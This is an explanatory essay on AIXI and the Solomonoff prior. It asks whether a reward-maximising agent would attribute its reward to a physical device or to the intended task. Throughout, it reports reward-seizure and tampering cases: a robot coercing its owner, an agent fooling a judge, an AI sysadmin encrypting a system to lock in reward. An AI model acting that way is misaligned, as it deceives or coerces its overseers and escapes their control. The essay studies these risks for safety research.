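# Does the Solomonoff prior favour the hypothesis that reward comes from a physical mechanism?

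## The Solomonoff prior and an agent that must infer what produces its reward

The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, is a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s as a general method for predicting sequences. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and tries to collect as much reward as it can.

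Reward reaches AIXI as a number on an input channel. Nobody tells the agent why the number is high or low, so it has to infer the reason. Its designers presumably arranged for reward to follow when the agent does some task. But the number the agent receives is also determined by the state of a physical device. The agent could explain its reward by the task or by the device, and both explanations can fit everything it has seen so far. An agent that acts on the physical explanation may have reason to take control of the device and defend it (reward seizure). Which explanation AIXI would favour depends partly on how many bits each one takes up as a program, and there are serious arguments on both sides about which is shorter.

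### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer. Its head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run every program because it can imitate every other Turing machine. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, define it as a machine for which, given any machine T, there is a string of bits that can be placed before T's input to make the universal machine produce the same output as T. A universal machine is much like an ordinary computer with as much memory as it needs.

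The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the two standard examples. A string of 10,000 ones can be printed by a short loop, and the only part of the loop that depends on the string's length is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits in binary. A string that records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, because almost certainly no program is much shorter than a print statement that lists every toss.

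There are 2^m strings of m bits but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so not every string can have a program shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) requires a description to be complete, meaning that it picks out a single object. The phrase "ten thousand coin tosses" is short, but it fits an enormous number of strings, and specifying which one is meant takes the full 10,000 bits. The same requirement applies to any hypothesis about reward. "Reward for good work" is brief in English, but a program has to fix what counts as good work in every case it covers.

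No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. One can search for shorter and shorter programs, but as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, there is usually no way to tell whether the shortest one found so far is close to the shortest possible. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal machine, although switching machines changes all complexities by at most a fixed constant. People who claim that one hypothesis is shorter than another are therefore estimating, relative to a machine they may not have named.

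### The prior

Suppose your watch shows one o'clock. The natural hypothesis is that it is one o'clock, but *A Philosophical Treatise* notes that the reading would be explained just as well if it were three o'clock and the watch were two hours slow, or if a friend had reset the watch as a joke. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that is consistent with the data. That seems right, but a person who considered all these theories equally likely could learn nothing from a watch. The theories must also be ranked, and Occam's razor suggests ranking them by simplicity.

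Solomonoff's prior does both jobs. Feed a universal machine a program made of fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ), since each bit has to come out right. The prior probability of seeing a sequence that begins with x is then the chance that such a random program makes the machine print something that begins with x. In symbols, with U for the universal machine, p for a program and ℓ(p) for its length in bits:

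$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that the output may continue after x. The sum runs over every program that fits, as Epicurus would want, and each contributes less the longer it is. (The encoding has to ensure that no program is the opening stretch of another. Given that, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.)

Comparing three programs shows how steeply the prior's weight falls as program length grows. The lengths below are invented, and a program that described anything like our world would be far longer, but the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference in length.

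| Length | Weight | Share among the three | Share after the 10-bit program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 79.9% | 0% |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Two extra bits divide a program's weight by 4, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The prior odds of two hypotheses are the ratio of their weights before any evidence, so the 10-bit program starts with odds of 4 to 1 over the 12-bit one. The last column shows what happens if the next observation contradicts the 10-bit program. Its weight falls to zero, and the other two keep their ratio of 256 to 1. Data doesn't change the odds between two deterministic programs as long as both predict it correctly.

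Many programs can express the same hypothesis, and the hypothesis's weight is the sum of their weights. It takes 1,024 distinct 20-bit programs to match the weight of one 10-bit program. The sum can matter when a hypothesis has very many variants, but the probability of a given sequence depends mainly on the short programs. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives the probability M(x) of a sequence x as about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, with an error in the exponent that grows only logarithmically with the length of x.

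The main attraction of predicting this way is that a bad start causes only a limited amount of error. If a deterministic program with prior weight w generates the sequence, then the probabilities that the weighted mixture assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w over the whole infinite future. For a true program of 20 bits, this limit is about 14. However, the bound applies to a predictor that only observes the sequence, and an agent must also act.

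### From prediction to action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, then the environment outputs an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. An environment program takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Each environment program is one hypothesis about the agent's world, and AIXI considers all of them, giving a program of length ℓ a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Deterministic programs suffice because a noisy environment behaves like a mixture of deterministic ones.

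Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. In cycle k, with a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a stands for actions, o for observations, r for rewards and q for environment programs. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The first k−1 of those cycles have already happened, so a program that gets the agent's actual history wrong contributes nothing. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. The sums over o and r average that total over possible futures, in proportion to the weight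 of the programs that predict each future. The max signs between them are there because the agent will choose its best action again in every later cycle, after seeing what has happened by then. The arg max selects the current action with the highest result.

A small case (with invented numbers again) shows the two halves at work. Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so that AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. There are two buttons:

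- Under the 10-bit program, the left button pays 0.2 and the right button pays nothing.
- Under the 12-bit program, the left button pays nothing and the right button pays 1.

The left button is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the right button 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. AIXI presses the right button, although it considers the program in which that button produces reward only a quarter as likely as the other. So predicting what AIXI does requires knowing how much reward each hypothesis assigns to the available actions, as well as how much weight each hypothesis has.

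*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AIXI's optimality as an average: no other agent gets a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment, and Hutter shows that no agent that acts can have a general guarantee like those available for pure prediction. Because the prior is part of the standard by which AIXI counts as optimal, the optimality result offers no protection if the prior favours an odd account of where reward comes from.

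### A belief about reward is part of a whole program

In AIXI's formula, a single program q outputs both the observations and the rewards, and its length determines its weight. Hutter says of AIXI's knowledge in general that any ontology (any division of the world into kinds of things) "is implicit in these programs". Informal descriptions, however, encourage readers to picture AIXI's model of the world as separate from its theory of reward. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe an environment as dynamics plus a reward function, and say that AIXI is uncertain about both.

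Saying that AIXI believes its reward comes from some source therefore means that, among its surviving programs, most of the weight lies on those that compute r from that source. Such a program might simulate a room with a machine in the corner and contain a line that copies a value from the machine into the reward output. Nothing in the program has to be labelled "cause of reward", and AIXI never has to extract a cause from it. For the agent's purposes, the programs differ only in what they predict will follow each course of action.

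Under Kolmogorov complexity, describing two things jointly takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing them separately. If a program already simulates part of the world to produce the observations, a reward rule can refer to that part without describing it again. The complexity of a hypothesis about reward is then the number of extra bits it needs, given the shortest world model that goes with it. Two people can agree on how complicated a task sounds and still disagree about how many extra bits it needs, because they assume different things about what the rest of the program already contains.

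The formula has no term for the agent's designers. Hutter introduced the split between observation and reward because humans would eventually be part of the environment and would want "to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the humans' intentions reach the agent only through their effects on the two input channels. An environment program may simulate the designers and their wishes if that helps it reproduce the history in few bits, but it gets no extra weight for matching the interpretation they intended.

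### An ideal case

Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs the weights of all programs that fit a history, and no procedure can compute those exactly. In Hutter's terms, its actions are only limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but we may not be able to tell when it has settled. A cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but its computation time grows as t·2^l, which is impractical for any l of interest. Rougher approximations do run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Agent theorists mostly use AIXI as a limiting case, to show what follows from a prior and a goal with unlimited computing power.

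AIXI can't model itself as an object in the world, but it can model the hardware that delivers its reward. It considers only computable environments (more precisely, a slightly wider class that programs can approximate from below), and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI itself falls outside that class. The exclusion applies to the agent's own computation. The reward hardware is computable, so an environment program can simulate it, including how the agent's actions affect it.

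Researchers have disagreed for some time about what AIXI would do about that hardware. Hutter guessed informally that a robot with an AIXI brain would probably not hack its own reward system, because it would die and lose its long-term reward, but he expected it to manipulate or threaten its teacher. He also pointed to work on the "delusion box", an imaginary device with which an agent can rewrite its own inputs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, take it as known that a sufficiently intelligent approximation of AIXI would modify its reward signal. They also ran simulations in which an agent moved around a small grid where one tile set all future rewards to the maximum. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to that tile. They knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the position of the ordinary reward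 dispenser. The simulations are decent evidence about what a planner does once its model includes such a tile, but they don't test whether an agent that starts from the Solomonoff prior would arrive at that model.

Two questions remain. The first is whether, among the environment programs that reproduce an agent's reward history, most of the prior's weight goes to those that compute reward from the task its designers meant, those that compute it from the state of a device the agent might reach, or some other kind. The second is whether the prediction of reward seizure depends on the device programs having most of the weight, or whether a small share would be enough, as it was for the right-hand button.

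## The two hypotheses and why the same history fits both

Suppose an agent answers questions. In each cycle it prints an answer on a screen, and an operator reads it and presses a key marked 1 or 0. The key sets a memory cell in the computer (the reward cell) to the same number, and the computer sends the cell's value to the agent as its reward. The designers want correct answers, so they have told the operator to press 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

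*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) analyses a similar set-up. An agent prints text for a human operator, who types in a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In both set-ups, the reward depends on a person and then on the hardware that carries it to the agent. After a thousand questions, the agent has a record of its answers and rewards, and has to work out what connects them.

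### Four candidate sources

When the agent gets a reward of 1, four things are normally true: the answer is correct, the operator believes that it is correct, the operator has pressed 1, and the cell holds 1. The reward could depend on any of the four, and only an unusual event would make some of them true and others false.

| What happens | Answer correct | Operator believes it | Key 1 pressed | Cell holds 1 |
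|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, and the operator notices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer that convinces the operator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, and the operator presses 1 under threat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, and a program writes 1 into the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the agent receives the number in the last column, because the computer reads only the cell. But if the agent's whole history consists of rows like the first two, it can't tell from its rewards which column they follow.

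Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, collect cases that resemble the lower rows. A real agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand where an inexpert human judge would think it was holding the object. They also imagine a household robot whose owner gives rewards with a remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel, so the robot coerces the owner instead. It takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is less than the maximum.

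The last two columns of the table both give mechanism hypotheses, since a key and a memory cell are both devices that deliver reward. The wire between them, or the register into which the computer copies the cell's value, could be added as well. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen describes a similar chain. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera films the box, and a character-recognition program turns the picture into a reward. The reward could equal the number on the box, the number that the camera sees, or the number that comes down the wire. He calls the hypothesis about the box the distal model and those about later links proximal models (μdist and μprox in his papers). The names come from the problem of distal content, a philosophical puzzle about why a thought is about a distant tree and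 not the light that the tree reflects into the eye.

The hypothesis that reward depends on the operator's belief is neither the task hypothesis nor a mechanism hypothesis. The belief isn't a device that delivers reward, but an agent that thinks its reward depends on it has no reason to prefer a correct answer to a convincing one. Cohen and colleagues make this point about their own agent, whose set-up favours correct solutions only to the extent that the operator is good at recognising them.

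Cohen and colleagues treat the key in two ways. In their introduction, the dangerous hypothesis is that reward depends on "which key is pressed on a certain computer". Later, they want their agent to adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the operator gives, rather than whatever the computer has stored. The operator gives reward by pressing a key. The passages differ because the introduction is about an AIXI that can act on the whole world, while the later passage is about an agent that shares a sealed room with its operator.

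### Exact definitions

A claim that a program's reward is "about" the answer or the cell needs a definition that doesn't rely on labels inside the program, and Cohen and colleagues supply one. A feature of the real world is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. For this purpose, it must take a value at least once between any two of the agent's actions. A program models a feature with its reward output if, for every possible sequence of actions and in every cycle, the rewards it outputs have the same probabilities as the feature's values would have in the real world if the agent took those actions.

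Let C be the feature that equals 1 when the agent's latest answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let D be the value of the reward cell when the computer reads it. Then:

- The task hypothesis is an environment program that models C with its reward output.
- The mechanism hypothesis, in the version that refers to the cell, is an environment program that models D with its reward output.

A history contains only one of the possible sequences of actions, so both programs can fit it. They give the same rewards for any history in which C and D have always been equal, but different rewards in any cycle in which C and D differ.

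An intervention is an action that changes the reward device without doing the task, so that the two hypotheses predict different rewards. Suppose the agent prints a wrong answer containing a string of characters that exploits a bug in the display software and writes a 1 into the cell. The task program outputs a reward of 0 and the mechanism program outputs 1. If the agent had printed the same string after a correct answer, both programs would have output 1. That would be tampering, but it wouldn't be an intervention in this sense and the agent would learn nothing from it about which program is right. Cohen and colleagues imagine a slower route, in which the agent tricks the operator into starting some process outside the room that ends with a change to a memory cell. (An operator's mistake can also make C and D differ without any action on the agent's part. Assume for now that the operator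 makes none.)

An agent that maximises reward according to a program maximises whatever feature of the real world that program models. So an agent that plans with the task program tries to give correct answers, while an agent that plans with the mechanism program tries to get a 1 into the cell, whether by answering correctly or by some other means.

The definition is so strict that a program with a false theory of the display bug models neither C nor D, even if it plainly simulates a memory cell and copies the cell's value into the reward. A looser definition is enough for comparing description lengths, under which the task program computes reward from a simulated answer and the mechanism program computes it from a simulated device.

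AIXI can represent a change to the reward cell because the cell is part of its environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes that environment as a Turing machine that receives actions on an input tape, calculates on separate working tapes, and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. A simulated operator, key and cell would be on the working tapes, where the program can let an action change them. Only the final copy of the cell's value goes onto the output tape. Everitt and Hutter note that such models treat the agent as separate from its environment, which is rarely true of a real machine.

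### What the history does to the odds

Write T for the task program, M for the mechanism program and h for the history so far. Let w(T) and w(M) be their prior weights, and let P_T(h) and P_M(h) be the probabilities that the two programs give to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions that the agent took. By Bayes' rule, the weight of T after the history is

$$w(T\mid h)=\frac{w(T)\,P_T(h)}{\sum_q w(q)\,P_q(h)}$$

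where the sum runs over all environment programs q. The weight of M has the same denominator, so the denominator cancels when one divides one weight by the other:

$$\frac{w(M\mid h)}{w(T\mid h)}=\frac{w(M)}{w(T)}\times\frac{P_M(h)}{P_T(h)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the history than the other. Under the Solomonoff prior, the prior odds are 2 to the power of ℓ(T) − ℓ(M), the difference between the two programs' lengths.

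A deterministic program gives a history probability 1 if it reproduces the history exactly and 0 if it doesn't. If both programs reproduce it, the likelihood ratio is 1/1, and

$$\frac{w(M\mid h)}{w(T\mid h)}=2^{\,\ell(T)-\ell(M)}$$

The history no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the odds between these two programs depend only on their description lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mechanism program is 5 bits shorter than the task program. Then the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour, both before the first question and after ten million questions. If it is 5 bits longer, the odds stay at 1 to 32. A long history rules out many other programs, which can raise the combined probability of these two, but the odds between them don't change.

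The odds between programs that involve chance also stay the same, as long as the programs assign equal probabilities to what happens. Otherwise, the odds shift towards the better predictor. Cohen and colleagues use a bound on this shift in one of their proofs. If two models' probabilities for the events that occur in an episode differ by at least ε, the odds shift by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε), so a difference of 0.9 shifts them at least tenfold. They also point out that the posterior doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Every program takes the actions as given, so a thousand honest answers are not in themselves evidence that the reward depends on honesty.

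The mechanism and task hypotheses each have multiple versions, whose weights add up. Versions of the task hypothesis can differ, for example, in how they compute what counts as correct. Having multiple versions therefore doesn't by itself favour the mechanism hypothesis.

### True, short and acted upon

Discussions of reward seizure often conflate three claims about the mechanism hypothesis: that it is true of the physical set-up, that it is short, and that the agent will act on it. Cohen and colleagues' introduction moves quickly from the first claim to the third. They write that the hypothesis about the key will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true, and that AIXI would then take over the world to control its reward if it could.

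The hypothesis about the cell is true of the example, as the bottom row of the table shows. But under the formula for the posterior odds, a true hypothesis gains on a false one only when the two predict different things, and without an intervention (or an accident) the task and mechanism programs never do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge later in the same paper that if nothing has ever tampered with the memory, models of both kinds can accurately predict everything that follows from the agent's normal behaviour. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen goes further and calls the two accounts "equally correct" for an agent that never interrupts the chain. Holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera would distinguish them, because the reward would then follow the paper and not the box. So for the true hypothesis to dominate, either the agent must try something like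 the sheet of paper or the prior must already favour the mechanism.

A true hypothesis isn't necessarily short. A chess program's reward comes from a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game, but Cohen thinks the model "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one that includes the planet and the computer.

The length of a hypothesis doesn't determine what the agent does, either. In the earlier example, AIXI pressed the right-hand button even though the program under which that was the better choice had only a fifth of the weight. Conversely, an agent could be certain of the mechanism hypothesis and still answer every question correctly, if correct answers were the only way it knew to get a 1 into the cell. Cohen's argument for reward seizure needs six assumptions, only one of which is that the mechanism hypothesis is plausible. An intervention may also lose the agent reward.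 Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough. An AIXI with very little weight on the mechanism hypothesis might therefore never find out that the task hypothesis is false.

An agent might also seize control without believing the mechanism hypothesis. Cohen says that an agent convinced its reward equals the number on the magic box would do good, because the box is assumed to measure how good the world is, but might still seek power to make sure things go well. An agent that believed the task hypothesis could likewise guard its power supply to keep answering questions.

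### Two hard cases

Suppose the designers' goal is to keep the reward cell at 1. Then C and D are the same feature, and any program that models one models the other. No intervention is possible, because changing the cell is doing the task. An agent that seized the computer and held the cell at 1 would be doing what its designers literally asked for. In practice they would probably object, which would mean that they had wanted something else, such as a 1 that the operator had put there. That feature differs from D as soon as something other than the operator writes to the cell.

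The two hypotheses can remain distinct even when a task is about hardware. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator whose reward depends on how well a computer performs and whether it is intact. The program discovers a variable in the computer's memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward, and finds that changing this variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts encrypting the whole system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the reward again. The task and the reward device are in the same machine, but they are still distinct features because the variable can be high while the computer is useless to its owners.

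In the other hard case, no action can reach the cell and the operator never errs. Then C and D are equal under every sequence of actions, and a program that models one again models the other. One program may still compute reward from a simulated answer and another from a simulated cell. But AIXI uses programs only for their predictions, which are identical here, so its actions don't depend on which of the two it believes.

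Cohen and colleagues try to achieve something like this with their sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about rewards from the current episode. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, those rewards are already fixed. But they are stored in computer memory, which something could alter later, a worry Cohen and colleagues raise themselves. The agent also has to learn that the cell is out of reach. A program that falsely predicts that printing a certain string of characters will set the cell to 1 can still fit the history until the agent prints that string.

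## The argument that the physical mechanism has the shorter description

If the task program and the mechanism program both reproduce the history, the odds between them depend only on their lengths. The mechanism program has to simulate a computer with a particular memory cell inside it, but the task program may need the same simulation to reproduce the agent's observations. Once a program simulates the operator, the key and the computer, it can get the reward by copying one number out of the simulation. A program that rewards correct answers also needs a definition of a correct answer, which makes it longer.

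The argument has four premises:

1. Rich observations force every good program to model the operator, the computer and their surroundings, which takes W bits.
2. Given that model, an instruction to read the reward off the cell takes L more bits.
3. Given the same model, a rule that computes the reward from whether the agent has done the intended task takes T more bits. (In the earlier formulas T was the name of the task program. From here on it is this number of bits.)
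4. If human judgement defines the task, T is larger than L.

The mechanism program is then W + L bits long and the task program is W + T bits long. The prior odds in favour of the mechanism are

$$\frac{2^{-(W+L)}}{2^{-(W+T)}}=2^{\,T-L}$$

The length of the world model, W, cancels out, so the odds are the same whether the model takes a million bits or a trillion. If L = 50 and T = 500, which are invented numbers for illustration, the odds are 2^450 to 1, or about 3 × 10^135 to 1, in favour of the mechanism.

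### Which parts are published

The argument in this form is a reconstruction from pieces that appeared separately. Cohen and colleagues claim that the hypothesis about the key is true, but a true hypothesis can have a long description. They also point out that AIXI's class contains a program for the key hypothesis, but this is only because the class contains one for every computable hypothesis, including the task hypothesis if some program can compute whether the task is done.

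Cohen comes closer in the Hear This Idea interview. He says that once an agent has to model the world in a lot of detail anyway, the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees is no longer very complex to represent. He says this in conversation and doesn't derive it. The claim is also weaker than the fourth premise, because a hypothesis can be simple without being simpler than its rival. Cohen's own argument for reward seizure requires only that the two hypotheses be comparably plausible, or at least that the task hypothesis not be far more plausible.

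Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis with a description 30 bits shorter than another's gets about a billion times the weight. Two hypotheses that each need hundreds of extra bits will therefore have comparable weights only if their lengths are nearly equal.

If T exceeds L, the physical mechanism is the favoured hypothesis rather than just a plausible one. The claim that T exceeds L comes from combining Cohen's remark with a separate literature on how complicated human values are. That literature is about writing goals into an AI, not about what AIXI would believe.

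### Must a good program contain the reward device?

The case for the first premise is that a program without a model of what produces the observations has to store them bit by bit. Imagine that a camera in the room sends the agent a million bits per cycle, and that a model of the room would let a program work out half of them. If the model costs a billion bits, it pays for itself after 2,000 cycles. From then on, the program without the model is the longer one, and it falls further behind in every cycle. (These numbers are invented too.)

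Some theorems about agents support this argument, but only by analogy. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* (2025) that any agent able to generalise to multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. Their proof assumed a deterministic agent that can observe its environment fully. Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which brings the result closer to AIXI's situation. But AIXI's environment programs are predictive models by definition, and the theorems don't show whether the shortest of them contains anything like a memory cell. Cohen and colleagues similarly treat their agent's model as a black box, because it need not include any representation of the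 world's state that people would recognise.

The premise seems strongest if the shortest program simulates the whole universe from its physical laws. For simplicity, *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a LessWrong essay about a different problem with AIXI, assumes that the universe and its initial conditions have a succinct description that the agent can infer. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalise such a program for simulating every atom. The program also needs no extra code to include the reward cell in the simulation.

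The essay adds that a more realistic agent would work with a local model of reality. One commenter describes a model that represents nearby objects at varying levels of detail and includes microscopic physics only where it matters. Such a model could represent the computer as a grey box under the desk. The camera's picture of the room would look the same whichever cell inside the box held the reward, so a program would not need to simulate the cells to predict the observations.

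W cancels only if the two world models are nearly identical. Suppose that W is a million bits, and that the mechanism program needs another 1,000 bits to describe the inside of the computer, which the task program can leave out. The mechanism program is now 1,001,050 bits long and the task program 1,000,500, so the odds are 2^550 to 1 in favour of the task. A difference of 0.1 per cent in the world model has reversed the result. Cohen accordingly limits his remark to agents whose tasks "really require understanding computers and cameras" and the way infrastructure works, and he doesn't think it applies to a chess program.

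The operator is a bigger problem than the computer.

The simulated cell holds the right number only if the simulated operator presses the right key, so the simulation must reproduce the operator's verdict on every answer in the history. The mechanism program can do without a definition of correctness only because the simulated operator judges the answers, and the description length must include the bits that describe this judgement.

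In the sealed room of Cohen and colleagues, the operator types a reply as well as a reward. The observations then depend on what the operator thinks of the answers, so any program that predicts them well needs a detailed model of the operator's judgement, and the bits for that model count towards W. But suppose the question-answering agent sees only the next question on a prewritten list. Now only the rewards depend on the operator's judgement, so the bits that describe it count towards L. If the operator judges by the rule the designers intended, these come to about 500 bits. L rises to 550 while T stays at 500, and the odds are about 10^15 to 1 against the mechanism. The first premise therefore requires observations that reveal how the operator judges, and a high-resolution picture of the room may not show this.

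### How many bits does it take to find the cell?

An 8-gigabyte memory has about 69 billion one-bit cells, and a 36-bit address can pick out any one of them. With L = 50, that leaves 14 bits for the instruction that copies the cell's value into the reward. Such a short instruction is only plausible if the world model already represents the computer as a list of numbered cells. If the world model is a simulation of atoms, the cell is a patch of silicon, and the program has to specify where the patch is, how much charge counts as a 1, and when to read it.

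*AIXI and Existential Despair* uses a much larger figure for a similar quantity. Its agent sits in a box with one input wire and one output wire, and the essay stipulates that defining the signals on the two wires takes 10,000 bits on top of a full description of the universe. If L were 10,000 and T were 500, the task program would be 9,500 bits shorter.

However, L is the extra description length needed to locate the cell, given a program that can already produce the observations. To read the observations out of a simulated world, that program must already specify where they enter the agent's computer, and when and how to read them. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that every model has to locate the input wire, so the comparison depends on the extra description length needed to locate the output wire as well. The essay's author replied that this extra length seemed "substantially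 lower", though still large enough for the essay's argument.

The reward cell is probably easier to specify than a second wire, because it is in the same computer as the observations and perhaps right next to them in memory. A program could then read it at the same moments and in the same way, and the instruction might amount to "take the next cell too". L could then be well below 50. The version of the mechanism hypothesis that refers to the key would usually have a longer description, because the key is further from the agent's input.

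Designers might be able to raise L on purpose. In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the agent has to receive this message somehow, for instance through a button. The mechanism hypothesis can then become "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is a little longer than before, while the task hypothesis is unchanged. Cohen thinks such moves might increase the gap arbitrarily, and would like people to investigate. But one short exception covers any number of demonstrations with the same button, so repeating them adds almost nothing. To cancel a lead of 450 bits, the designers would need exceptions that don't follow a simple pattern.

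Another commenter on the essay objected that informal reasoning can't justify a figure like 10,000 bits, because AIXI measures complexity by program length, not by how complicated a description sounds to people. The author replied that the figure was a stipulation. The same objection applies to any estimate of L or T made without an actual program.

### Is a rule for the task longer?

A correct answer has no address in memory, so the task program needs some way to work out which answers are correct. The usual argument that this takes many bits is that human values are complex. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes this thesis as a major theme of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. The wiki states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, as the claim that no short program captures what people care about.

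A longer article, also called *complexity of value*, sets out the reasoning, starting from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another, and the article claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python.

It also describes an imagined conversation in which someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a person in a simulated world. The person objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the person's answers contains information that the AI couldn't have derived from the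 earlier ones, and the rule would have to include all of it.

If the operator asks the agent how to comfort a grieving friend, a rule that sorts good answers from bad ones would need much of the same information. On this view T = 500 is far too low, since 500 bits is about 60 characters of plain text. The article's example is a specification of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With L still at 50, the odds in favour of the mechanism would be 2^7,950 to 1.

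The article's thesis is about an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", but by the first premise, an environment program already contains a simulated operator. T counts only the bits that the rule needs on top of that, and the rule could use simulated textbooks or refer to what the simulated operator wants. So a world model that shortens the rule for reading the cell may also shorten the definition of the task.

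The article's case against compression is also weaker for AIXI than for a real machine. It relies on the fact that most strings can't be compressed much. But human values came from evolution and history, not a random draw, and a short program might be able to reproduce that process. The article itself mentions that a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolution until it produced a species like ours. It dismisses the idea because this would take an unrealistic amount of computing power (and would involve creating and discarding a vast number of sapient species). The Solomonoff prior ignores computing power, so AIXI can't exclude such programs. Human values may therefore be complex for every practical purpose and still have a short program in the sense that determines T.

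Many tasks have little to do with values. If the task is to output an even number, the rule only has to check the last binary digit of the answer. The table shows how the odds vary with the task when L is 50, using invented values of T.

| Task | T | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Output an even number | 10 bits | About 1 trillion to 1 for the task |
| Add two numbers correctly | 60 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the mechanism |
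| Give good advice | 500 bits | About 3 × 10^135 to 1 for the mechanism |

The fourth premise excludes the even-number task, because human judgement doesn't define evenness. It is less clear whether the premise excludes an agent that answers factual questions. *complexity of value* suggests that fact-finding, unlike values, may have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. If so, correct answers to factual questions may need a much shorter rule than good advice does, although the rule would still have to interpret the questions.

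T may also be smaller than it looks, because a program that only has to reproduce a history can leave out any part of the specification that no question so far has depended on. If that part is the last 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification, leaving it out saves 400 bits and multiplies the program's weight by 2^400. The shortened program still computes reward from the answer and not from the cell. However, an agent that planned with it might give answers that the designers would hate, since the article argues that value is fragile and that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value. To dominate the prior, the mechanism program has to be shorter than the shortest answer-based rule that fits the history. That rule approaches the full length of the intended rule only as the questions test more of the intended rule.

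## The argument that the intended task has the shorter description

A program needs to simulate the physical world only if the agent's observations depend on it. Suppose an agent plays chess and observes only positions on a board. Cohen grants that such an agent would probably have a large bias against the mechanism hypothesis, which has to specify Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell where the computer records a win.

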